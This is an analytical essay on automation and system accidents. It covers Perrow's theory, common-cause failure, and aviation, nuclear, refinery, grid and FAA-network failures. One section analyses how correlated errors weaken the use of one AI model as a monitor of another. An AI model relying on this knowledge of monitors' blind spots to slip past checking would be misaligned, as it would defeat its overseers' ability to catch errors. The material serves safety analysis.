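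The dispute is also hard to settle because no number of safe years can disprove a theory that predicts an accident "eventually", and if an accident does happen, investigators can nearly always find a mistake that someone could have avoided. Perrow explained that catastrophes are rare even where the danger is real, because a release of poisonous gas, for example, kills thousands only if the wind, the time of day and the nearby population all make it worse. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential, and none had a comparable result.

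The theory can be tested, though. Perrow cites work by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in petrochemical plants and, by his account, supported the theory. He also accepted contrary evidence. When computer clocks rolled over to the year 2000, many small systems failed but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

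*Machine Failing* objects on different grounds, arguing that military software accidents often have causes that people already knew about and could have fixed. During the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the battery's software had grown during long, continuous operation. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction but not given it priority, because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

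The article blames the practice of letting users try software only when it is nearly finished and too expensive to redesign. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that the plane was descending when it was climbing. An engineer who worked on the ship's combat system had argued years earlier for a display showing whether an aircraft was gaining or losing altitude. Without it, the crew had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, although problems identifying friendly aircraft had already appeared in training.

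*Machine Failing* concedes that parts of these accidents fit Perrow's theory. In the Vincennes case, the system may have reassigned the airliner's tracking number to another aircraft at a critical moment. In one of the Patriot cases, radars operating close together produced false missile tracks. The article deliberately reexamines accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the older theories, which makes for a harder test of its argument, but a handful of American cases can't show how common fixable causes are. Perrow would also agree that most accidents are preventable. The article does establish that an investigation shouldn't stop at "the system was complex", because that explanation can hide a decision by a supplier or a buyer.

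### What a shared cause does to a second check

Suppose two redundant checks each miss a fault once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both miss it in 0.001 × 0.001 of cases, or once in a million.

Now suppose a tenth of each check's failures come from a cause that disables both checks. Both then fail from that cause in 0.1 × 0.001 of cases, or once in 10,000. Independent failures add less than one in a million (0.0009 × 0.0009), so the total stays at about once in 10,000. A safety case based on independence would understate the risk by a factor of about 100.

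Engineers call this common-cause failure. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs. A fourth engine with the same missing ring would not have helped. Making each check more reliable also helps less than people expect. If two checks each become ten times more reliable but a tenth of their failures still have a shared cause, joint failures fall by a factor of ten, rather than the factor of a hundred expected if the checks failed independently. Even if only one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, two checks that each fail one time in 1,000 will fail together two times in a million instead of one.

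### When one AI model checks another

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check the output of another, but buying the second model from a different supplier may not make its errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

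The common-cause formula requires the rate at which both models are wrong together, so the 60% figure, which describes what happens once both are wrong, does not belong in it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often models are wrong together by asking GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The models were right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases.

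For two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). The table applies this formula to a first model that makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases, paired with each of three possible checkers. The figures for the second and third checkers use averages from the study.

| Checker | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers disputed |
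|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent | 74 | 6 | 74 |
| Equally accurate, correlation 0.56 | 32 | 48 | 32 |
| Weaker model, 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 44 | 36 | 304 |

A checker that is right 92% of the time therefore catches only 40% of the first model's errors. It is still useful, since the error rate in cases where both models agree falls from 8% to about 5%, but the rate would be below 1% if the models' errors were independent. The formula's result is close to the direct count by Hossain and colleagues, who found that the models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

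The weaker model catches more errors because it makes different ones. It also flags 304 correct answers as wrong, and a person has to separate those from the 44 real errors. With about seven false alarms for every real error, an operator may soon stop reading the flags.

Adding more models helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent models would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of these items were ambiguous, and people also disagreed about them, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of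 the shortfall from nine votes.

Studies of other tasks have found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. The cause is not settled. Similar training data is an obvious possible explanation, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

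All of these studies used sets of test questions, so their correlations can't be applied directly to a control room. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also cites a proof by other researchers that correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole panel fails at once. Infrastructure operators can check the AI with something other than a language model, an option mostly missing from these experiments. A conventional calculation of line loads would not share the training of an AI that recommends switching plans, but a bad plan would still pass the check if both relied on the same out-of-date repair list.

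### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Several writers have argued that AI will have normal accidents. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, add AI to Perrow's chart and conclude that such an accident is only a matter of time. They draw on a 2018 paper by Matthijs Maas for the point that pressure to deploy before competitors can reduce testing, and on a 2021 paper by Alan Chan for the point that models can do harm when real data differs from their training data. Both are good reasons to expect accidents, but neither depends on Perrow's theory, because rushed testing and unfamiliar data can make a single component fail without any surprising interaction.

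As evidence of complexity, Bianchi and colleagues point out that GPT-3, an early language model, had 175 billion parameters and that nobody could readily interpret its workings. But Perrow used the term to mean unplanned interactions between a system's parts, including its equipment and its people. An opaque model can still fail in a simple way, by giving a wrong answer that somebody acts on. Their better argument is that neural networks remove checkpoints. Older translation software worked in separate steps, and developers could check the output of each one. A single neural network now does the whole job, so nobody can catch an error partway through.

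The paper is inconsistent about coupling. It states early on that AI meets Perrow's criteria exactly, but later says that current models are not tightly coupled because few systems connect one model to another. The forecast that this would change looks more plausible now than in 2023, since infrastructure organisations are adopting the AI agents that Thapa and colleagues describe. An agent that passes its output straight to other software removes some of the slack that a person used to provide. However, the number of organisations adopting agents does not measure how tightly their systems are coupled.

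The examples in the paper do not show system accidents either. They include a mistranslated greeting that led to an arrest and children using a voice assistant to order toys. A designer could have anticipated both the wrong output and the missing confirmation step. The paper also presents Chernobyl as unfolding much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow did not regard it as a system accident. To support the claim, someone would have to sort a set of AI incidents by Perrow's test of whether the designers had foreseen how the failures would interact.

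Normal accident theory's practical advice is sound even if its prediction that accidents are inevitable is wrong. For a car that takes spoken instructions, Bianchi and colleagues suggest a screen where the driver confirms each operation, which would loosen the coupling between the language model and the brakes. The screen adds slack only if the driver has enough time and information to refuse.

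## What aircraft accident investigations found

After an airline crash, investigators can often establish to the second what the automation did and how the pilots responded. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and search teams recovered its flight recorders from the seabed nearly two years later. The recorders held 1,300 kinds of measurement from the aircraft's systems and two hours of cockpit audio. Investigators can also read training files, test results and correspondence between a manufacturer and its regulator, so they can trace a pilot's difficulty to a decision made years earlier.

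Recorders don't capture what a pilot was looking at or thinking, so investigators have to infer why the pilot acted as they did. Hindsight can distort that inference, because an investigator who knows that the aircraft stalled also knows which of a dozen signals mattered. Accident reports also cover only failures, so they can't show how often crews fail when they take over from automation. A crew that loses the autopilot, flies by hand for a minute and lands normally may leave little trace unless a researcher was observing the flight. Some reports also arrive late. IATA, the airlines' trade association, is worried about widespread delays in completing investigations, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

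### Air France 447 and the sudden takeover

An Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were at the controls. French investigators concluded in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the flight computers detected conflicting speed readings, they disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust and switched the controls to a backup mode called alternate law.

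A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. In normal law, the A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but in alternate law they only sound a warning.

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot takes control and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
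| 11 s | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The co-pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling up. |
| About 1 min 40 s | The captain returns. The speed readings become invalid and the warning stops, while the aircraft falls at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2 min 10 s | The co-pilot lowers the nose. The readings become valid and the warning sounds again. |
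| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea. |

None of the three speed displays was wrong for longer than 61 seconds during the fault that began this sequence, and the engines and controls responded normally until the end. But the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost much of its speed and stalled. The stall then caused the speed readings to fail a second time.

The stall warning then began to discourage the right action, which was to lower the nose. The computers trigger the warning when the angle of attack is too high, but they treat the angle readings as invalid if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. They do this because the sensors need enough airflow to work and the designers wanted to prevent false warnings. On this flight the nose was so high that the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped during a deep stall. When the co-pilot lowered the nose,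 the measured speed rose, the angle reading became valid again at more than 35 degrees, and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

This reversal probably did not change the outcome. It began after the crew had failed to respond to 54 seconds of continuous warning, and the BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover. But it made the captain's task harder, because he entered the cockpit just before the warning stopped.

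The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the messages they displayed to the crew listed only consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The cockpit had no display of the angle of attack. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one point it was set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The altitude instruments did show that the aircraft was climbing, however, and the second co-pilot noticed and told his colleague to descend.

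Nobody knows why the co-pilot kept pulling up. The BEA ruled out his seating position and suggested several other explanations, including surprise, his focus on keeping the wings level and his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. The recorder did not store the speed shown on his own display or the position of the flight director bars, and this data might have helped investigators choose between the explanations.

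Airbus, Air France and the European regulator had all known about the icing. Air France replaced the probes on its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. The regulator had decided not to require the replacement. All three relied on a procedure for unreliable airspeed that crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to use. The two co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but without the many messages they saw over the Atlantic, and they had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Bainbridge had warned about this lack of practice.

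Crews in the earlier incidents faced the same kind of fault as flight 447, and nearly all who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant, yet their aircraft did not stray far from their flight paths. Crews therefore often misunderstood the situation, but usually survived. Flight 447 differed in its long, steep climb. This rough comparison suggests that a pilot who holds the aircraft steady in the first seconds can survive being confused about the cause.

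### Asiana 214 and mode confusion

Asiana flight 214 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, killing three of its 291 passengers, although nothing on the aircraft had failed. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The captain flying the plane was new to the Boeing 777 and had an instructor beside him. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye, and they were too high.

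The confusion was about the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to hold a chosen speed. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to a preset altitude. The crew had already set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that height, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD.

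In HOLD mode, the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and does not control speed. This lets a pilot set the thrust by hand during a descent without the motors working against the input. The pilots' main displays showed HOLD, but nobody in the cockpit noticed, and the pilots still expected the autothrottle to control the speed.

Their expectation had a basis in the design. If a 777 flies too slowly, an inactive autothrottle can normally engage itself and add power, but this protection does not work in HOLD. A pilot who had learned to expect the protection would have been right in most situations, and would rarely have encountered the exception on ordinary flights.

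At 500 feet the aircraft was close to its target speed of 137 knots, but it was still slowing, with the engines at idle. *Asiana 214*, from the aviation news service AIN, reports that the descent rate increased to 1,500 feet per minute while the instructor said only "sink rate". A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. The instructor pushed the throttles forward four seconds later, too late for the engines to build enough thrust.

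This accident has the main features of mode confusion. The mode changed as a side effect of an action the pilot took for another purpose, the new mode removed a function he was relying on, and only a word on a display showed the change. The crew of Air France 447 may also have been confused about modes, although in that accident the computers changed mode by themselves after the speed readings failed. When the flight director bars reappeared, they were in a different mode that neither co-pilot read out, and the BEA thought the co-pilot flying might not have understood that the stall protection was gone. A drill for equipment faults would do little about this kind of error, because the equipment may be working as designed.

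Some of the conditions for the error existed before the flight. Strauch found that Asiana discouraged its pilots from flying by hand. An FAA test pilot had objected to the same autothrottle behaviour during certification of a later Boeing aircraft, the 787. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's documentation did not adequately describe the complicated autothrottle and autopilot systems.

Boeing told the investigators that the aircraft's systems had worked as expected. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that the autothrottle had removed a protection without adequate warning. The NTSB put the crew's actions in the probable cause and the complexity of the systems among the contributing factors. Christopher Hart, its acting chairman, told reporters that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (*Military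 & Aerospace Electronics*, 2014). The evidence establishes that the crew's actions and the systems' complexity both mattered, but choosing which to call the cause is partly a judgement about who should have prevented the error.

### The 737 MAX and an assumption about pilots

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s with new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). The software did this by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

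The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators criticised this reliance on a single sensor. On both flights the sensor in use gave a false high reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. When a pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds and pushed again, because the reading was still high. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed the controls to his first officer, who could not keep control of the aircraft.

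Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and correct such a movement of the tail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing tested this assumption by moving the tail in a simulator, without reproducing the sensor fault that would cause the movement. A real fault also shook the control column to warn of a stall and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to deal with several problems at once, rather than the single problem given to the test pilots, and had no indication that the problems shared a cause.

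This was a common-cause failure in terms of the earlier arithmetic on redundant checks. Boeing counted on the pilots as the safeguard against a false activation of MCAS, but the reading that caused the false activation also set off alarms that made the pilots less likely to diagnose it.

AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about how pilots would respond, but did not clearly explain how to account for multiple alerts. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". He added that the NTSB's recommendations did not include an analysis of the pilots' own actions.

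The Lion Air crew could not have known they were fighting MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. The previous evening, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and completed the flight. The fault was survivable, but the next crew did not benefit from what the earlier one had learned. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) reports that the airline had failed to detect a miscalibrated sensor and had documented the earlier problems poorly. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, describes Boeing as the catalyst in a disaster that would not have happened without the other factors.

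The Ethiopian crew had more information, since Boeing had told airlines about MCAS after the first crash. Boeing's instruction was accurate, but the flight conditions made it hard to complete. The crew switched off the electric trim, as advised. With the engines still at take-off thrust, the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

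Investigators disagreed publicly about this crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) blamed MCAS's repeated nose-down commands. The NTSB accepted that MCAS was at fault but disputed the bureau's explanation of the false reading. The NTSB attributed the reading to an impact, most likely with a bird, and called the finding that crews lacked documentation misleading because airlines had received the information four months earlier. France's BEA had joined the NTSB in asking for a fuller analysis of the crew's performance, according to a BEA statement (2023).

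*Aviation Week*'s *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved thought the pilots' performance played an even greater part than the design. The facts support the narrower criticism that a report that leaves out the crew's actions can't explain why the thrust stayed high, an explanation other airlines could have used in training. But a crew's mistakes don't excuse a design that depended on quick, correct action amid several alarms. National interests were also at stake, since Ethiopia was investigating its own airline's flight and the Americans were commenting on an American aircraft.

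### Accident rates by generation of aircraft

These crashes need to be compared with the flights that landed safely. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jets, plus a few recent additions, into four generations and gives the ten-year average of fatal accidents per million flights for each.

| Generation | Main technology | Latest fatal accident rate |
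|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (early 1980s) |
| 2, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 (late 2000s) |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays and flight management computers | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4, from 1988 | Computer-controlled flight with limits on pilots' commands | 0.04 (2025) |

The fourth generation's rate is equivalent to one fatal accident in 25 million flights. The aircraft flown on Air France 447 and Asiana 214 belong to that generation, but their accidents happened too long ago to count in the latest average. The 737 MAX belongs to the third generation, whose average includes both of its crashes. Those crashes account for little of the difference between the two generations, because the third generation's rate of 0.14 per million flights amounts to about two fatal accidents a year at its 2025 traffic of 14.3 million flights.

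The dataset leaves out the 2025 Air India crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established its cause. The aircraft, a Boeing 787, was also fourth-generation, but including the crash would raise that generation's rate by less than 0.01. Definitions make a bigger difference when comparing datasets. IATA (2026) counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, whereas Airbus counted three, partly because IATA includes propeller-driven airliners.

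These rates make it hard to argue that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, but they don't show how much of the improvement it caused. The figures for the first two generations come from decades when training, regulation and air traffic control were also worse, and Airbus itself gives credit to training, regulation and safety culture. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because they flew in the same decade, but the aircraft may differ in age, airline and route. Airbus also has an interest in the result, because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

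Accident rates fell most for the kinds of accident that each new technology was meant to prevent, which suggests that automation contributed to the improvement. Accidents in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% less frequent in the third generation than in the second, and Airbus credits better navigation displays and terrain warnings. Loss-of-control accidents were 91% less frequent in the fourth generation than in the third, which is consistent with the introduction of computers that limit what a pilot can command.

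A terrain warning informs the pilot, and a limit on commands intervenes only near the edge of safe flight. Neither takes over the flying, so pilots stay in practice and aware of what the aircraft is doing. The rates are therefore weaker evidence for automation that does the whole job until it no longer can. Even a protective limit can cause trouble when it is lost, as it was on Air France 447. The BEA thought the co-pilot might have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

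### From fixed rules to learned behaviour

The automation in these accidents followed rules that engineers had written, so investigators could find the 60-knot condition and the HOLD logic and work out exactly what each would do. Boeing could fix MCAS by making it compare the readings from both sensors and by limiting how often it acted. A learned system may have no single rule to find. If a company has kept the exact version of the model and its inputs, investigators may be able to reproduce a bad decision, but reproducing it would not tell them why the model made it or which other situations would produce the same mistake.

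Aviation's safety record is no easier to transfer to AI. By the statistical rule used earlier for automated plants, showing with 95% confidence that the fatal accident rate is below 0.04 per million flights would take 75 million flights without a fatal accident. The world's fourth-generation jets together would need about three and a half years to make that many flights. An AI model that its developer replaces every few months would never build up such a record, unless there were good grounds for counting the old version's results towards the new one.

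The pilots' difficulties apply better to AI, because these difficulties did not depend on how the computers reached their outputs. An engineer who takes over from an AI agent may also receive a list of symptoms without their cause, or not know that a change of settings has removed a protection. The engineer may also not get a clear signal to take over. The A330's computers disconnected the autopilot because they could compare three speed readings, but an AI that relies on one out-of-date record may keep issuing plausible instructions.

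Boeing's simulator tests suggest how developers should check a safety case that depends on a person catching the AI's mistakes. They should reproduce the underlying fault, with every alarm and misleading reading it would cause, and measure how long ordinary operators take to find the problem. Telling the operators in advance what will go wrong, or showing them only the AI's bad output, would repeat Boeing's mistake.

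## What investigations of plants, power grids and networks found

Operators of a power station or an electricity grid often have an hour or more to respond to a failure, while the crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes. They can also consult colleagues and make telephone calls. In several of the best-documented failures, the extra time helped little because the operators kept trusting a misleading instrument or alarm system.

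Investigators of these failures rarely have records as complete as a flight recorder's, and the fault that misleads operators can also damage the evidence. At Three Mile Island, the alarm printer fell more than two hours behind events and jammed at one point. In the 2003 blackout, the software that failed also handled logging.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to release the rising pressure, but then stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape.

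The 1979 report of President Carter's commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, reconstructed what the operators saw. A lamp on the control panel went out when the valve's opening mechanism lost power, so it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators saw that the lamp was out and concluded that the valve had closed.

They also had no gauge for the amount of water around the reactor core, so they inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that normally holds steam above the water. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer. The level therefore rose while the plant was losing coolant.

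Emergency pumps had started automatically after about two minutes. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. So they shut off one emergency pump and reduced the flow from the other. This would have been sensible if the valve had been closed and the pressurizer level had reflected the water in the whole system.

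Other readings indicated a leak. Pressure was falling and the pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the operators were used to high temperatures there because a valve had been leaking before the accident. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the main panel. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. When they closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., the leak had lasted two hours and 22 minutes and the core was badly damaged.

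Kemeny's commission found that the Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, but it also criticised the training, the procedures, the control room and the industry's handling of earlier warnings. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, pressed for clearer instructions, but they did not reach Three Mile Island in time. Because two crews at different plants had drawn the same wrong conclusion from similar readings, it is hard to blame the accident on one unusually poor crew.

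### Milford Haven and the alarm flood

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff spent hours trying to steady the plant. At 1:23 p.m., about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously.

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that a valve at the outlet of a distillation column was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the column but could not leave through the outlet. It spilled over into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and filled a drum meant to catch small amounts of liquid. The excess then broke a corroded pipe.

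In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. If they had divided the alarms evenly, each would have had 4.8 seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and respond. Even at 20 seconds per alarm, the two of them would have needed about 46 minutes to deal with them all. Engineers call this an alarm flood, meaning more alarms in a short time than an operator can read and act on. Later industry guidance recommends far lower rates.

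An alarm flood can develop even if every alarm is reasonable by itself. Engineers usually set alarms one at a time, asking whether an operator would want to know that a certain temperature or level had passed its limit. A large disturbance pushes dozens of measurements past their limits at once, and the system reports the consequences of one problem as dozens of separate problems. The 737 MAX crews faced a smaller version of this when one bad sensor set off several warnings.

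At Milford Haven the alarms also failed to direct operators' attention, because the system gave too many of them a high priority. The displays gave operators no overview of the process. An overview could have exposed the false valve reading, because if liquid is entering a column while the next vessel runs dry, the liquid must be collecting somewhere, whatever the valve's indicator shows. An operator who is silencing an alarm every few seconds has little chance to work this out.

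The HSE treated the alarms as one of several causes. It also criticised instrument maintenance, a modification to the flare system that the company had not properly assessed, and the decision to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators a better chance of finding the closed valve, but they might still have missed it.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

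Nine years later, operators at FirstEnergy, the power company that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio, had the opposite problem. Their alarm system stopped working and gave no sign that it had. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its final report on the resulting blackout in 2004. A separate organisation, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to watch the wider region.

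| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 p.m. | MISO's state estimator, which calculates the condition of the grid from measurements, stops giving usable results. |
| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls. |
| 2:41 and 2:54 p.m. | The main server running the alarms fails, followed by its backup. |
| 3:05 p.m. | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects. |
| 3:32 p.m. | A second line disconnects. |
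| 3:41 p.m. | A third line disconnects. |
| 3:42 p.m. | A FirstEnergy operator tells computer support that something is seriously wrong. |
| 4:06 p.m. | A fourth major line disconnects, and the failure begins to spread out of control. |
| 4:13 p.m. | The cascade is over. About 50 million people have lost power. |

For 88 minutes, from 2:14 to 3:42, the operators did not realise that their alarms had stopped working. The alarm software had got stuck while processing one event, and new events piled up behind it. The screens still displayed the grid, although they updated slowly, so the operators could have found the lines that were out of service. But they relied on alarms to prompt them to look. The computer staff knew that servers had failed, and they restarted one, but they did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

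The backup server did not help in this common-cause failure, because the stalled alarm program moved to it along with everything else. MISO's trouble began when an analyst switched off the state estimator's automatic runs to correct an error and forgot to switch them back on.

People outside the control room noticed that something was wrong. At 2:32 p.m. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, called about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's staff replied that they had not seen this happen, and more calls followed.

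Trusting the alarms over a caller is reasonable if the alarms work. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 such calls are correct, and that a working alarm system misses only 1% of real events. It would be silent for about 10 of the 950 correct calls and for all 50 mistaken ones. So when a call comes in and no alarm has sounded, the caller is right only about one time in six. But if the alarm system has failed, its silence carries no information, and the caller is still right 95% of the time. The operators' judgement of the call depended on the assumption that the alarms were working, which they had no routine way of checking.

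The Task Force also blamed FirstEnergy for letting trees grow too close to its lines and for not understanding how weak its system was. It concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed might have prevented the wider blackout, which eventually cut off more than 60,000 megawatts. The operators could have taken this drastic step but did not know it was needed.

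### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The FAA's telecommunications network, which carries radar data and radio calls between its sites, became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* reports that staff at the Indianapolis center noticed first, when they had trouble talking to flight crews. The instability reached 17 of the 22 high-altitude centers. The FAA halted traffic in Chicago and then, at 3:54 p.m., all departures in the country, according to The Korea Times' *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic control communications outage* (2026). It lifted the order at about 8:15 p.m.

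Technicians searching for the source found that a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, were sending about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Both sites had new routers, the devices that direct data through a network. The technicians soon focused on El Dorado, where the contractor L3Harris had been working that afternoon.

The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave a fuller account to a House subcommittee on 1 December, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. An L3Harris technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October, and he had difficulty again when he returned on 13 November. He did not know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it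 through". The router then flooded a backup copper line with messages, which spread through the network to the centers.

The evening before, L3Harris had attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit, as Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Its statement did not mention a forced installation. L3Harris had asked a manufacturer, which it did not name, for a software change. According to WSVN, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new router, believes its device worked as the installer had configured it, and told reporters that nobody had asked it to update its software.

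On 2 December the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, told a Senate subcommittee that the router was misconfigured and had created a "loop of data". The Associated Press noted that this differed somewhat from Bedford's explanation (*Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*, ABC News, 2026). Duffy blamed the outage on an error by the vendor, but accepted that the FAA should have supervised the vendor more closely. He also said that L3Harris had inadequate equipment for monitoring the network.

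These accounts may describe different steps in the same failure. A bad line could have left the new router in a faulty configuration, causing it to send messages that the older routers could not handle. Each party emphasises a step that somebody else was responsible for. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist quoted in Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, expects lawsuits to discourage candour. Bedford described the FAA's root-cause analysis as preliminary. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Duffy asked the department's inspector general to investigate on 2 December, and that Duffy and L3Harris disagreed about whether the company had handed over the network logs. Nobody outside the dispute can say which step mattered most until someone independent has examined those logs.

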